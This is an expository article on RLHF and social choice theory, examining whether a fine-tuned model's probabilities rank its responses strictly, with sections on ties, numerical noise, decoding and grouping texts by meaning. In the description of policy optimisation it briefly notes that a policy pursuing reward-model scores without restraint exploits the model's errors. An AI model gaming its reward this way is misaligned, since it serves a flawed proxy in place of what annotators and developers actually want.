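# Does a fine-tuned language model's policy rank its possible responses, and is RLHF therefore a voting rule?

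## What does it mean to say that a trained model ranks its possible responses?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model according to people's judgements of its output. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Annotators often disagree, so RLHF has to combine many people's preferences into one model. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions, addresses the same kind of problem, and since 2023 a growing number of researchers have used it to analyse RLHF. Some of them treat the trained model as the result of an election in which the possible responses are the candidates. That comparison requires knowing whether the election returns an order of all the responses, a single winner, or a set of probabilities.

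A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a longer text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If "dark" has a probability of 0.1 as the first token and "blue" has 0.4 after "dark", the model will begin its response with "dark blue" 4% of the time. Researchers call the resulting distribution over whole responses a policy and write it π(y|x), the probability of response y given prompt x.

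Suppose that a prompt asks for a colour for a front door and that only three responses are possible. A policy might give "red" a probability of 0.5, "blue" 0.3 and "green" 0.2. Each request returns one colour, and about 500 of every thousand requests return red. The "policy ranking" is the order obtained by sorting the responses from most to least probable, which here is red, blue, green. The model never outputs this order, which exists only in the sense that anyone who knows the three probabilities can work it out.

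### The three stages of RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic RLHF pipeline into three steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes them in detail for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

RLHF starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which labellers write good answers to prompts and developers train the model to imitate those answers. The InstructGPT team used about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model, called the reference model or π_ref, is the starting point for preference training.

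Next comes the reward model, a function r that gives every response a score. OpenAI's labellers saw several outputs for one prompt and ranked them. Developers often break such rankings into pairs, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain. To connect scores with choices, they usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which an annotator prefers y to y′ with probability

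1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))).

If red has a reward of 2, blue 1 and green 0, annotators should prefer red to blue 73% of the time and red to green 88% of the time. Only the differences matter, so rewards of 12, 11 and 10 would predict the same choices. Training searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable by minimising the sum of −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) over all comparisons, where y⁺ is the response the annotator chose, y⁻ is the other one, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

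In the last stage, policy optimisation, the model answers prompts without any human labels (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy. The usual objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The expectation E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of responses drawn from the policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the same responses. It is zero when the two models agree, and otherwise positive. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a policy that pursues its scores without restraint will exploit its errors. A large penalty weight β keeps the policy close to the reference model, and a small one lets it move further towards high rewards. (Halpern and colleagues use β for the inverse, so "large"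 and "small" change places in their formulas.)

If RLHF is an election, its electorate can be small. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors to label data and wrote that their procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". RLHF also isn't the only stage of training that changes the model's probabilities. Lambert describes it as now one part of post-training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers.

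### Rankings, and three kinds of voting rule

A strict total ranking places one response above the other in every pair, with no ties. It has no cycles, so if red ranks above blue and blue above green, then red ranks above green. A weak ranking also compares every pair and has no cycles, but it allows ties. Three colours allow six strict total rankings and thirteen weak ones. Sorting the colours by probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives a strict total ranking, but probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 give only a weak one because the first two colours tie.

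Both kinds of ranking discard the size of the differences between responses. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005 give the same order as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but users of a model with the first distribution would almost always see red. Ranking by reward loses information in the same way. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on RLHF with annotators of differing tastes, points out that two reward functions with the same order do not in general lead to the same fine-tuned policy.

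In voting terms, the annotators are the voters, the responses to one prompt are the candidates, and the annotators' preferences together form the preference profile. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses a profile of five people that fits the colour example. Two prefer red to green and green to blue, while the other three prefer blue to red and red to green.

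A ranking rule, also called a social welfare function, turns such a profile into an order of all the candidates. One ranking rule, the Borda count, counts how many times the five people rank each colour above another. Red scores 7, blue 6 and green 2, so the order is red, blue, green.

A winner rule, or social choice function, returns one candidate. Three of the five people prefer blue to both red and green, so blue is the Condorcet winner, the candidate that a majority prefers to each of the others. A winner rule that always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one returns blue.

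A lottery rule, or social decision scheme, returns a probability for each candidate. For example, drawing one of the five people at random and taking that person's favourite gives blue a probability of 0.6, red 0.4 and green 0. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) applies this idea to language models by defining a function that assigns a policy to every profile of rankings.

Rules that return the same type of output can still disagree. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) give a profile of 23 voters for which three well-known ranking rules produce three different orders, each with a different candidate on top. They also note that a rule need not return the same kind of object that the voters compared. Annotators can compare single responses while the rule returns a distribution over them, which is at least superficially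 what happens in RLHF.

### The claim in Xiao and colleagues

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, try to explain why RLHF works well in practice even though reward learning can violate almost every standard requirement on voting rules. Earlier work had shown, for instance, that it can fail to give a Condorcet winner the highest reward. Their explanation is that in real datasets each comparison usually comes from a single annotator. They prove that with such data a Condorcet winner, if one exists, gets the highest reward. Nearly all of their argument concerns the reward model, and they state in a footnote that by "RLHF" they mostly mean the reward-modelling step.

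To bring in voting theory, they define an aggregation rule as a function from preference profiles to strict rankings of the responses. They also call it a social choice function, a name that Conitzer and colleagues use only for rules that return one or more winners. They write that reward learning fits the definition because it returns a reward function whose values "define a strict total ranking over the responses". In another footnote, they say the appendix will discuss how policy optimisation preserves the ranking of the rewards.

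That discussion is in Appendix C, where Xiao and colleagues write that the fine-tuned model defines a distribution over the responses and that this distribution "induces a strict total ranking over the responses". They do not prove this, and their theorems do not depend on it. They then argue that if β is small enough, the response with the highest reward is also the most probable under the trained policy. They give no argument about the order of the remaining responses, so they deliver what they promised in the footnote only for the top place.

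The paper therefore contains one statement about rewards, one about probabilities, and one about how the two are related. Each can be false while others are true, as some invented numbers for the three colours show.

| Rewards (red, blue, green) | Probabilities (red, blue, green) | Strict total ranking by reward? | Strict total ranking by probability? | Same single response on top? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
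| 2, 1, 0 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | yes | yes | no |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | yes | no | yes |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | no | yes | no: red and blue share the top reward |

The training objective can produce all of these cases, because the optimal policy depends on the reference model as well as the rewards. In the top row, for example, the reference model might rarely have answered "red", and the penalty might be strong enough to keep red ranked below blue. Showing that the trained policy has a strict order therefore doesn't show that the order agrees with the reward model, and neither would establish agreement with the annotators.

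Xiao and colleagues write in section 4 that for generative models the distribution over responses is "more central than either the ranking of responses" or the choice of one winner. They contrast this with economics, which has typically studied full rankings, and political science, which has typically studied single winners. In their example, three annotators prefer one response and two prefer another. A model that always gave the majority's response would ignore the other two annotators entirely, and Xiao and colleagues consider it more balanced to give the responses 60% and 40% of the time. Both models have the same policy ranking, so an analysis that kept only the ranking could not distinguish them.

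For this reason they define a second kind of rule, the probabilistic aggregation rule, which maps profiles to distributions and is what we called a lottery rule above. In appendix C they also describe the fine-tuned model as a rule of this type, two paragraphs after describing its distribution as the source of a ranking. The two descriptions are compatible, since any list of probabilities can be sorted, but they have to be tested differently.

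The wording dates from June 2025. The *Publications* page on Xiao's personal website lists the paper under 2025 as submitted and under review. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites the paper for its majority and Condorcet results, together with the assumption of one annotator per comparison, rather than for its sentence about the policy.

### Why the type of output matters

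Other researchers also speak of a ranking in RLHF, but they usually mean the order of the rewards. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study reward learning this way in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) repeats the known result that fitting Bradley–Terry rewards gives the Borda ranking. It compares Nash learning from human feedback, which optimises a policy directly against pairwise preferences, to a lottery rule instead. The sentence in appendix C applies the language of rankings to the next stage, the model that people use.

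That move matters because a theorem about voting covers only functions with a particular type of output. Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns ranking rules. As Conitzer and colleagues present it, the rule must accept any profile and return a complete and transitive order. It must place A above B whenever everyone prefers A to B, and its order of A and B may depend only on how individuals order those two. With three or more candidates, only a dictatorship, in which one person's strict preferences always prevail, meets these conditions. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies this theorem to RLHF, along with Amartya Sen's theorem that no rule can both respect unanimity and grant individual rights to two or more people. Mishra states Sen's theorem for choice correspondences, which return a set of chosen candidates. Applying either theorem to a trained model requires first specifying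 which part of the training pipeline supplies the ranking or the chosen set.

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, are sceptical that social choice theory applies directly to RLHF. Voters in a textbook election rank every candidate on a fixed, finite list. RLHF annotators see a few samples from an unbounded space of responses, and the goal is a reward function that can score any response, including those nobody has compared. Dai and Fleisig argue that axioms for this setting must apply to scores rather than single winners. They find no clear counterpart for some familiar axioms, such as the requirement that a rule never end in a tie, or that a candidate whom a majority ranks first must win.

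In the five-person example, whether a policy satisfies a Condorcet axiom can depend on whether we read it as a ranking or a lottery. Suppose it gives blue 0.5, red 0.4 and green 0.1. The ranking puts blue, the Condorcet winner, first, which is all that Xiao and colleagues' definition of Condorcet consistency requires. But the lottery selects another colour half the time, so it fails any axiom that requires the Condorcet winner to receive all the probability. Halpern and colleagues also warn that a reward model with desirable aggregation properties need not produce a policy that has them.

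So the claim in appendix C raises three questions: whether a model's probabilities are ever tied, whether the ranking is of texts or of the answers they express, and whether it agrees with the reward model and with the annotators. If a ranking describes the result of training poorly, the next questions are whether a winner or a lottery describes it better, and which theorems about voting then apply.

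## When do a model's probabilities amount to a strict total ranking?

Ranking one prompt's candidate responses by probability gives two of the properties of a strict total ranking, because probabilities are numbers. The ranking compares every pair, since of any two probabilities, either one is larger or they are equal. It also contains no cycles, since if π(a) is at least π(b) and π(b) is at least π(c), then π(a) is at least π(c). Ranking responses by their number of characters would also have both properties.

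Any set of scores has these two properties, so we can't learn anything about the annotators from them. Xiao and colleagues give an example in which annotators prefer y1 to y2, y2 to y3, and y3 to y1. No ranking agrees with all three comparisons. A model trained on them still gives each response a probability. If the probabilities of y1, y2 and y3 are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the policy ranking puts y1 above y3, even though the annotators preferred y3 to y1.

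The one real condition left is that no two responses have the same probability, and Xiao and colleagues offer no argument for it. They write in a footnote that ties "can be resolved arbitrarily", but this concerns ties in the annotators' preferences. One of the axioms they propose, preference equivalence, even requires the policy to give equal probabilities to responses that the annotators treat in exactly the same way. In the three-way cycle, each response wins once and loses once, so a policy that satisfies the axiom gives each a probability of one third and has no strict ranking.

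### Do exact ties have probability zero?

Intuitively, a model is very unlikely to give two responses exactly the same probability, because its probabilities depend on billions of parameters that can vary continuously. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove a closely related theorem about transformers, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer converts the text so far into a vector, called a hidden state, from which it predicts the next token. The theorem says that, with probability one, different texts produce different final hidden states.

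The proof relies on real-analytic functions, which include polynomials, exponentials and most of the operations in a transformer. Mityagin (2015), in *The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function*, proves that such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. The squared distance between two hidden states is a real-analytic function of the model's parameters. If even one setting of the parameters makes that distance positive, the settings that make it zero have no volume. Developers draw the initial parameters from continuous distributions, so the probability of drawing one of those settings is zero. Nikolaou and colleagues show that this probability stays zero after gradient descent, because its steps can stretch and bend a region of parameter space but can't flatten it into a set without volume.

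Different vectors can still lead to equal probabilities, just as (1, 2) and (2, 1) have the same sum. The same method does extend to probabilities, though (own derivation). Let y and y′ be two different responses, each finishing with the token that marks the end of a text, and define

f(θ) = log π_θ(y|x) − log π_θ(y′|x),

where θ stands for the parameters. A linear map turns each hidden state into one score per token, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits z into probabilities, exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which are always positive. All these steps are real-analytic, and so is f. By Mityagin's theorem, we need only one θ at which f is not zero.

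Neither response is merely the beginning of the other, because both finish with the end token. So there is a first position k at which they have different tokens, a and b. In a model with position embeddings (vectors that encode where each token stands), we can choose parameters that make the prediction depend on position alone. Let all V tokens in the vocabulary be equally likely everywhere except at position k, and let a be c times as likely as b there. Writing |y| for the number of tokens in y, we get

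f(θ) = log c + (|y′| − |y|) · log V.

Only one value of c makes this zero, and we can pick another. The set of parameters at which y and y′ tie therefore has zero volume. The set of parameters at which at least one pair of responses ties also has zero volume, because there are only countably many pairs and a countable union of sets with zero volume has zero volume.

Whether training preserves this depends on the algorithm. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues covers gradient descent on the usual next-token loss with step sizes between 0 and 1. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) extends the argument to Adam, a popular optimiser, and to any twice-differentiable loss, assuming the parameters are real numbers. Neither result strictly covers proximal policy optimisation, a common algorithm for the last stage of RLHF, because it clips its loss, which makes the loss not differentiable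 at some points. This gap looks technical, because where clipping removes the gradient, the parameters don't change, so no new tie can arise.

There are exceptions even in exact arithmetic. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that if two tokens have identical embedding vectors, swapping one for the other leaves the hidden state unchanged. They think an adversary would have to engineer this, but it can also happen if a developer adds two tokens with the same initial vectors and neither appears in training. Gradient descent then makes the same update to both, so their vectors stay identical (own derivation).

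Near-ties occur among unused tokens. *To See the Unseen* (2026) examines Google's Gemma 3 models, which have a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, 99 of them deliberately unused. In the model with the smallest embeddings, the average cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) is 0.79 among unused tokens and 0.06 among ordinary ones. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) explains that a shared direction in the output embeddings lets a model give very low logits to all tokens that are never correct. Two texts that differ only in which unused token they contain will therefore have tiny, almost equal probabilities.

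The "probability zero" in these theorems refers to the random choice of initial parameters, and it guarantees no minimum gap between the probabilities of two responses. If annotators like two responses equally and the policy gives them 0.3000001 and 0.2999999, the ranking is strict, but a different random seed might have reversed it. A strict ranking in this sense is therefore no evidence that anyone preferred the higher response.

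### Infinitely many texts

Xiao and colleagues rank a finite list, y1 to yn. A language model with no length limit can produce infinitely many texts, and softmax gives each a positive probability. Sorting an infinite list may not give each item a place. The fractions between 0 and 1, for instance, have no largest member to rank first and no next-largest to rank second.

Probabilities avoid that problem because they can't add up to more than 1 (own derivation), so at most 1/p texts can have probability p or more. A text with a probability of one in a million therefore has at most 999,999 texts above it, and every text with positive probability has a finite rank. At least one text also has the highest probability, because only finitely many texts are as probable as a given text with positive probability or more so, and a finite set of numbers has a largest member.

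The ranking has no last place, however. If a text has probability q > 0, at most 1/q texts are at least as probable, so infinitely many are less probable. If there are no ties, the ranking has the same order as the counting numbers. This matters for any voting rule that scores a candidate by how many others it beats. Every text beats infinitely many others, so this score can't separate them, and we have to either restrict the list or count how many texts rank above each one.

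Real systems do limit the length of a text, so the list is finite and has a last place. It is still far too long to write down. If a response has 500 tokens with an average probability of 0.8 each (a geometric average), its own probability is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴⁹. The bound then guarantees only a rank no worse than about 3 × 10⁴⁸. (Longer texts tend to sink for this reason, and different wordings of one answer each take up a place, which is a separate difficulty.)

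### Ties in computed probabilities

The measure-zero argument applies to exact real numbers, but computers store probabilities in a fixed number of bits. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ texts of exactly 20 tokens, while a 64-bit number can take at most 2⁶⁴ values (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹). If software scores each text with one such number, more than 10⁸⁰ texts must share the same score (own derivation). The computed ranking of all the texts therefore has ties and is weak, whatever the exact probabilities are.

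These ties are rare among ten responses compared in 64-bit arithmetic. They are much more common in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format often used to run language models. Bfloat16 has at most 65,536 values, a quarter of the number of tokens in Gemma 3's vocabulary, so if software stores that model's logits in bfloat16, some tokens must tie at every step.

Most of those ties will be among tokens that the model almost never produces, but *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) finds exact ties between the two highest stored logits at 1.5% of 18,689 positions. These ties occur because bfloat16 keeps only eight significant bits, so stored logits between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Since e^0.125 is about 1.13, one token can be up to roughly 13% more probable than another and still get the same stored logit.

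*Vega-Fafnir* studies speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. This should give the same text as generating one token at a time, but rounding sometimes leads to a different choice, and 39.2% of those divergences begin at an exact tie. *FACT* (2026) makes a similar comparison, giving both methods the same preceding text. In bfloat16, they disagree at 128 of 12,800 positions, and about 92% of the disagreements occur at an exact tie. In 32-bit arithmetic, they agree at all 52,224 positions tested.

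When two tokens tie, software has to choose one. *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025), a theoretical study of decoding, calls ties "a curse" and limits part of its analysis to distributions without them. Ties do occur in its simulations, which break them in favour of the path the program encountered first. Such a rule always yields a strict order, but it adds information that the probabilities don't contain. It violates neutrality, voting theory's requirement to treat all candidates alike, because a candidate's place on a list can decide whether it wins.

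### Noise that changes the order

Rounding also makes a model's probabilities vary between runs. When a computer rounds as it adds, the result can depend on the order of the terms. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of the variation users see to the batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. Batch size affects how the hardware splits up its sums, and therefore how it rounds them. Users can't control the batch size because it depends on how many other people are using the server.

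The company asked Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with settings that always select the most probable token. It got 80 different responses. All 1,000 runs produced the same first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After the company replaced the relevant routines with versions whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the replacement routines' results still depend on the type of processor.

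In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show how such a switch happens. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. They tested four models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. For one model on a set of maths problems, the outputs diverged at some point on more than 90% of the examples in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares two 16-bit formats on a small model and finds a similar pattern. Where the outputs diverged, the top two tokens were almost always the same in both formats, but their order often differed.

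Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the noise by running each prompt 50 times and recording the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at every step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was greatest for probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 and negligible near 0 and 1.

That last finding is more reassuring for drawing samples than for ranking texts. Fu and colleagues also measured the logits and found similar noise at every level of probability. The noise is less visible in probabilities near zero because a small change δ in a token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. The logarithm of the probability changes by about (1 − p)δ, which is largest for rare tokens (own derivation). The order of two tokens depends only on the difference between their logits,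 so noise can swap two improbable tokens as easily as two probable ones. The log-probability of a whole response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so these errors can accumulate.

The studies disagree about whether larger or smaller batches make the noise worse. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, using sizes from 2 to 16 on a single processor. Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller batches, using sizes from 8 to 32 on two or four processors. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a single example that fits neither trend, in which a batch of eight identical prompts changed the output from token 58 onwards, while batches of 32 and 128 left it unchanged. The effect of batch size probably depends on which routine the software selects for each size, as Thinking Machines Lab's explanation suggests.

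Noise also affects training. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates responses and another updates the model. Thinking Machines Lab found a KL divergence of around 0.001 between the two programs' distributions in one of its training runs, although both used the same weights. A set of weights defines one policy in exact arithmetic, but in practice it can give slightly different policies, which may order responses with close probabilities differently. Using routines whose results don't depend on batch size brought the divergence to zero. These routines make the order reproducible, but two responses with the same stored score remain tied.

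### What decoding does to the ranking

Decoding turns a model's probabilities into a response, and developers often exclude unlikely tokens at this stage. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step, gives all the others a probability of zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Nucleus or top-p sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

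If red, blue and green have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a top-p cut-off of 0.75 changes them to 0.625, 0.375 and 0. Excluding one colour causes no tie, but with a realistic vocabulary the cut-off excludes thousands of tokens. Any text that contains an excluded token at any step has a probability of zero, so all such texts tie for last place.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes it as a distribution with all its mass on a single token. Over whole responses, one text gets a probability of 1 and every other text gets 0, so with three or more candidates at least two are tied and the ranking isn't strict. The chosen text also isn't always the one with the highest probability under the policy. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) notes that people often use greedy decoding to approximate the most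 likely sequence, but the approximation can fail even on texts of two tokens.

Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, the next token is 1 with probability 0.55 or 2 with probability 0.45. After B, the next token is 1 with probability 0.9 or 2 with probability 0.1. The most probable text is B1, with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and A1 is second, with probability 0.33. Greedy decoding starts with A and returns A1. A top-p cut-off of 0.6 discards B at the first step, so it gives A1 55% of the time, A2 45% of the time, and never B1.

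Temperature can reorder texts without removing any. A temperature τ raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1, so values below 1 favour the more likely tokens. This never changes the order of tokens within one step, as Fu and colleagues note when they contrast temperature with numerical noise, but it can change the order of whole texts. At a temperature of 0.5, we square each probability and rescale. The first token is then A with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69. The probability of 1 rises from 0.55 to 0.60 after A, and from 0.90 to 0.99 after B. A1 now has a probability of about 0.41 and B1 about 0.30, whereas at a temperature of 1 they had 0.33 and 0.36.

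| Text | Original probability | Temperature 0.5 at each token | Temperature 0.5 on whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| A1 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| A2 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| B2 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

The last column squares the probabilities of the four complete texts and rescales once. Squaring positive numbers preserves their order, and so does dividing them all by the same total. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a formula for the difference. With α = 1/τ, temperature at each token changes the probability of a text y from p(y) to

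p(y)^α / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_T),

where T is the number of tokens and Z_t is the sum of the α-th powers of all the token probabilities at step t. These divisors depend on the earlier tokens. After A the divisor is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, and after B it is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. B1 has the higher squared probability, but the larger divisor more than cancels its lead.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which temperature at each token favours choices with several moderately likely continuations, while sharpening whole texts favours choices with a few very likely ones. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same main title, gives a two-token example of the same conflict. Sharpening whole texts is harder because the rescaling involves every possible sequence. *Power-SMC* (2026) approximates this sharpening by generating several sequences and weighting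 them.

The order can change at moderate settings. In the example, A1 overtakes B1 at any temperature below about 0.79, and Yuan and colleagues used 0.7 with a top-p cut-off of 0.95 in their sampling tests. In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) built versions of top-k and top-p that rescale over whole texts and so preserve the proportions among the texts that remain. These versions performed worse than the ordinary ones in most of their tests, so the distortion isn't necessarily a mistake.

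Xiao and colleagues' sentence is about π(y|x), the distribution before any of these adjustments. Users receive responses from the adjusted distribution, which may rank a different text first and leave thousands of others tied at zero probability. A policy ranking therefore describes the model's output only for a stated decoding method. The ranking by π describes sampling at temperature 1 with no cut-off.

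## Are texts being ranked, or answers?

A policy gives a probability to every sequence of tokens, but annotators mostly care about the answer a response gives, and one answer can have many wordings. Suppose a prompt is a yes-or-no question. The text "no" has a probability of 0.30. Ten texts that mean yes ("yes", "yes, it is", "it is, yes" and so on) have 0.05 each, and many other texts share the remaining 0.20. The policy ranking puts "no" first, but the ten wordings of yes add up to 0.50, so a thousand requests would return about 500 yeses and 300 noes.

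The order of the texts doesn't determine which answer is more common. If each wording of yes had a probability of 0.02, "no" would still come first and the ten wordings could still follow it, but yes would total only 0.20 and be the less common answer.

We can rank answers by the total probability of their texts once someone has decided which texts give the same answer. If a length limit makes each group of texts finite, the earlier argument against exact ties between texts also applies to ties between totals, because some parameters make a single text in one group almost certain (own derivation). In exact arithmetic, a policy therefore ranks both texts and answers strictly, but the top-ranked text can give an answer other than the top-ranked one.

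The analyst chooses what counts as a candidate. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, list three options for RLHF: a response, a prompt together with a response, or the language model that wrote the response. Dai and Fleisig choose prompt–response pairs and represent each pair by numerical features, so two wordings with identical features would count as one candidate.

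### Competition between wordings

Researchers first met this problem in multiple-choice tests. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) discuss a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option on the list is "whirlpool bath". A language model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is right but not on the list, and give "whirlpool bath" less than "puddle". They also write that GPT-3 will choose "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but will choose "Canada" if the other option is "U.S. of A."

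Their remedy is to divide an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral prompt, such as "the answer is:". A rare wording has a low probability in both places, so the division removes much of its disadvantage. This relative score did best on most of their datasets, but not on all of them. For the largest GPT-3 model, the percentages of correct answers on three tests were:

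| Test | Probability of the text | Average log-probability per token | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

Each column comes first under one of the three scores. The scores all come from the same model, so even which answer counts as its best depends on how we turn its probabilities into an order.

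Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, give a condition under which unlisted wordings can't affect the result. If the total probability of all unlisted texts is smaller than the gap between the top two listed texts, the leader stays ahead even if every unlisted text means the same as the runner-up. With listed probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, the unlisted texts total 0.10 and the gap is 0.20, so the leader stays ahead. In the yes-or-no example, if the list contains only "no" and one wording of yes, the unlisted texts total 0.65 and the gap is 0.25, so the condition isn't met.

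Wiegreffe and colleagues found that developers can often satisfy this condition by listing the options in the prompt. When the prompt also included two worked examples, competition between wordings could have changed instruction-tuned models' choices on at most 5% of questions in each of three datasets. For prompts like these, the most probable text usually gives the most probable answer. An open-ended request for advice or an essay has no such list, and Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that we rarely know all the wordings of an answer.

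### Grouping texts by meaning

Another approach is to sample responses and sort them into groups. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure how uncertain a model is about meanings to detect answers that are arbitrary and wrong. In the usual version of this method, two responses belong together if each entails the other. A group's probability is the sum of its members' probabilities. *Semantic Energy* (2025) first rescales these probabilities to add up to 1 over the sampled responses. When the probabilities aren't available, researchers can use each group's share of the samples instead, as *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) explains. These studies use the group totals to calculate an entropy, but we can also use them to rank answers.

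The method assumes that the relation "means the same as" sorts texts into separate groups. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states that the relation must be symmetric and transitive. Transitivity means that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Logical equivalence is transitive, but the judgements of the classifier that tests for entailment may not be.

The order in which responses are compared can change which answer comes first (own derivation). In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), a program compares each new response with one representative of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches. Suppose the classifier matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C, and matches D with none of them. The four responses have probabilities of 0.20, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.45, respectively. If the program starts with A, it forms the groups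 {A, B}, {C} and {D}, and D comes first with 0.45. If it starts with B, it forms {A, B, C} and {D}, and {A, B, C} comes first with 0.55.

Some researchers instead group texts by the distance between their embeddings, as in *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026). An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and similar texts tend to have embeddings that are close together. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares automatic groupings with a human's. Two methods based on entailment and one based on embeddings scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on measures where 1 is a perfect match, and none was clearly best on every measure.

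Grouping by entailment suits short factual answers better than the long responses that annotators often compare. If one essay makes a point that another leaves out, the second doesn't entail the first, so they go into different groups. When responses are detailed enough, nearly every one is in its own group, so ranking answers is the same as ranking texts. Annotators also judge tone and clarity, so they may prefer one of two responses that mean the same thing.

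### Length

Each extra token lowers a text's probability. If each token has a probability of e⁻⁰·⁵, or about 0.61, then 50 extra tokens divide the text's probability by e²⁵, or about 72 billion, however good or bad they are.

The model can still give long answers most of the time. Suppose it replies "no" 1% of the time, and the other 99% of the time explains in 50 tokens why the answer is yes. At 0.5 nats per token, a typical explanation has a probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. "No" is some 700 million times as likely as that explanation, so it ranks higher. But the long answer's probability is spread over billions of wordings, and adding up their probabilities removes the penalty for length (own derivation).

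A common correction is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. A 10-token text and a 60-token text then rank equally if both average −0.5 nats per token. However, this correction also favors predictable padding. Suppose the 10-token text, with a total log-probability of −5 nats, gains a 50-token disclaimer that the model almost always words the same way, at −0.1 nats per token. The total falls to −10 nats, so the longer text is about 150 times less probable, but the average rises from −0.5 to −0.17 nats per token and the text moves up the ranking. Results in practice are mixed. As the table above shows, averaging raised GPT-3's score on HellaSwag by almost 20 percentage points and lowered it on ARC-Easy by 6.5.

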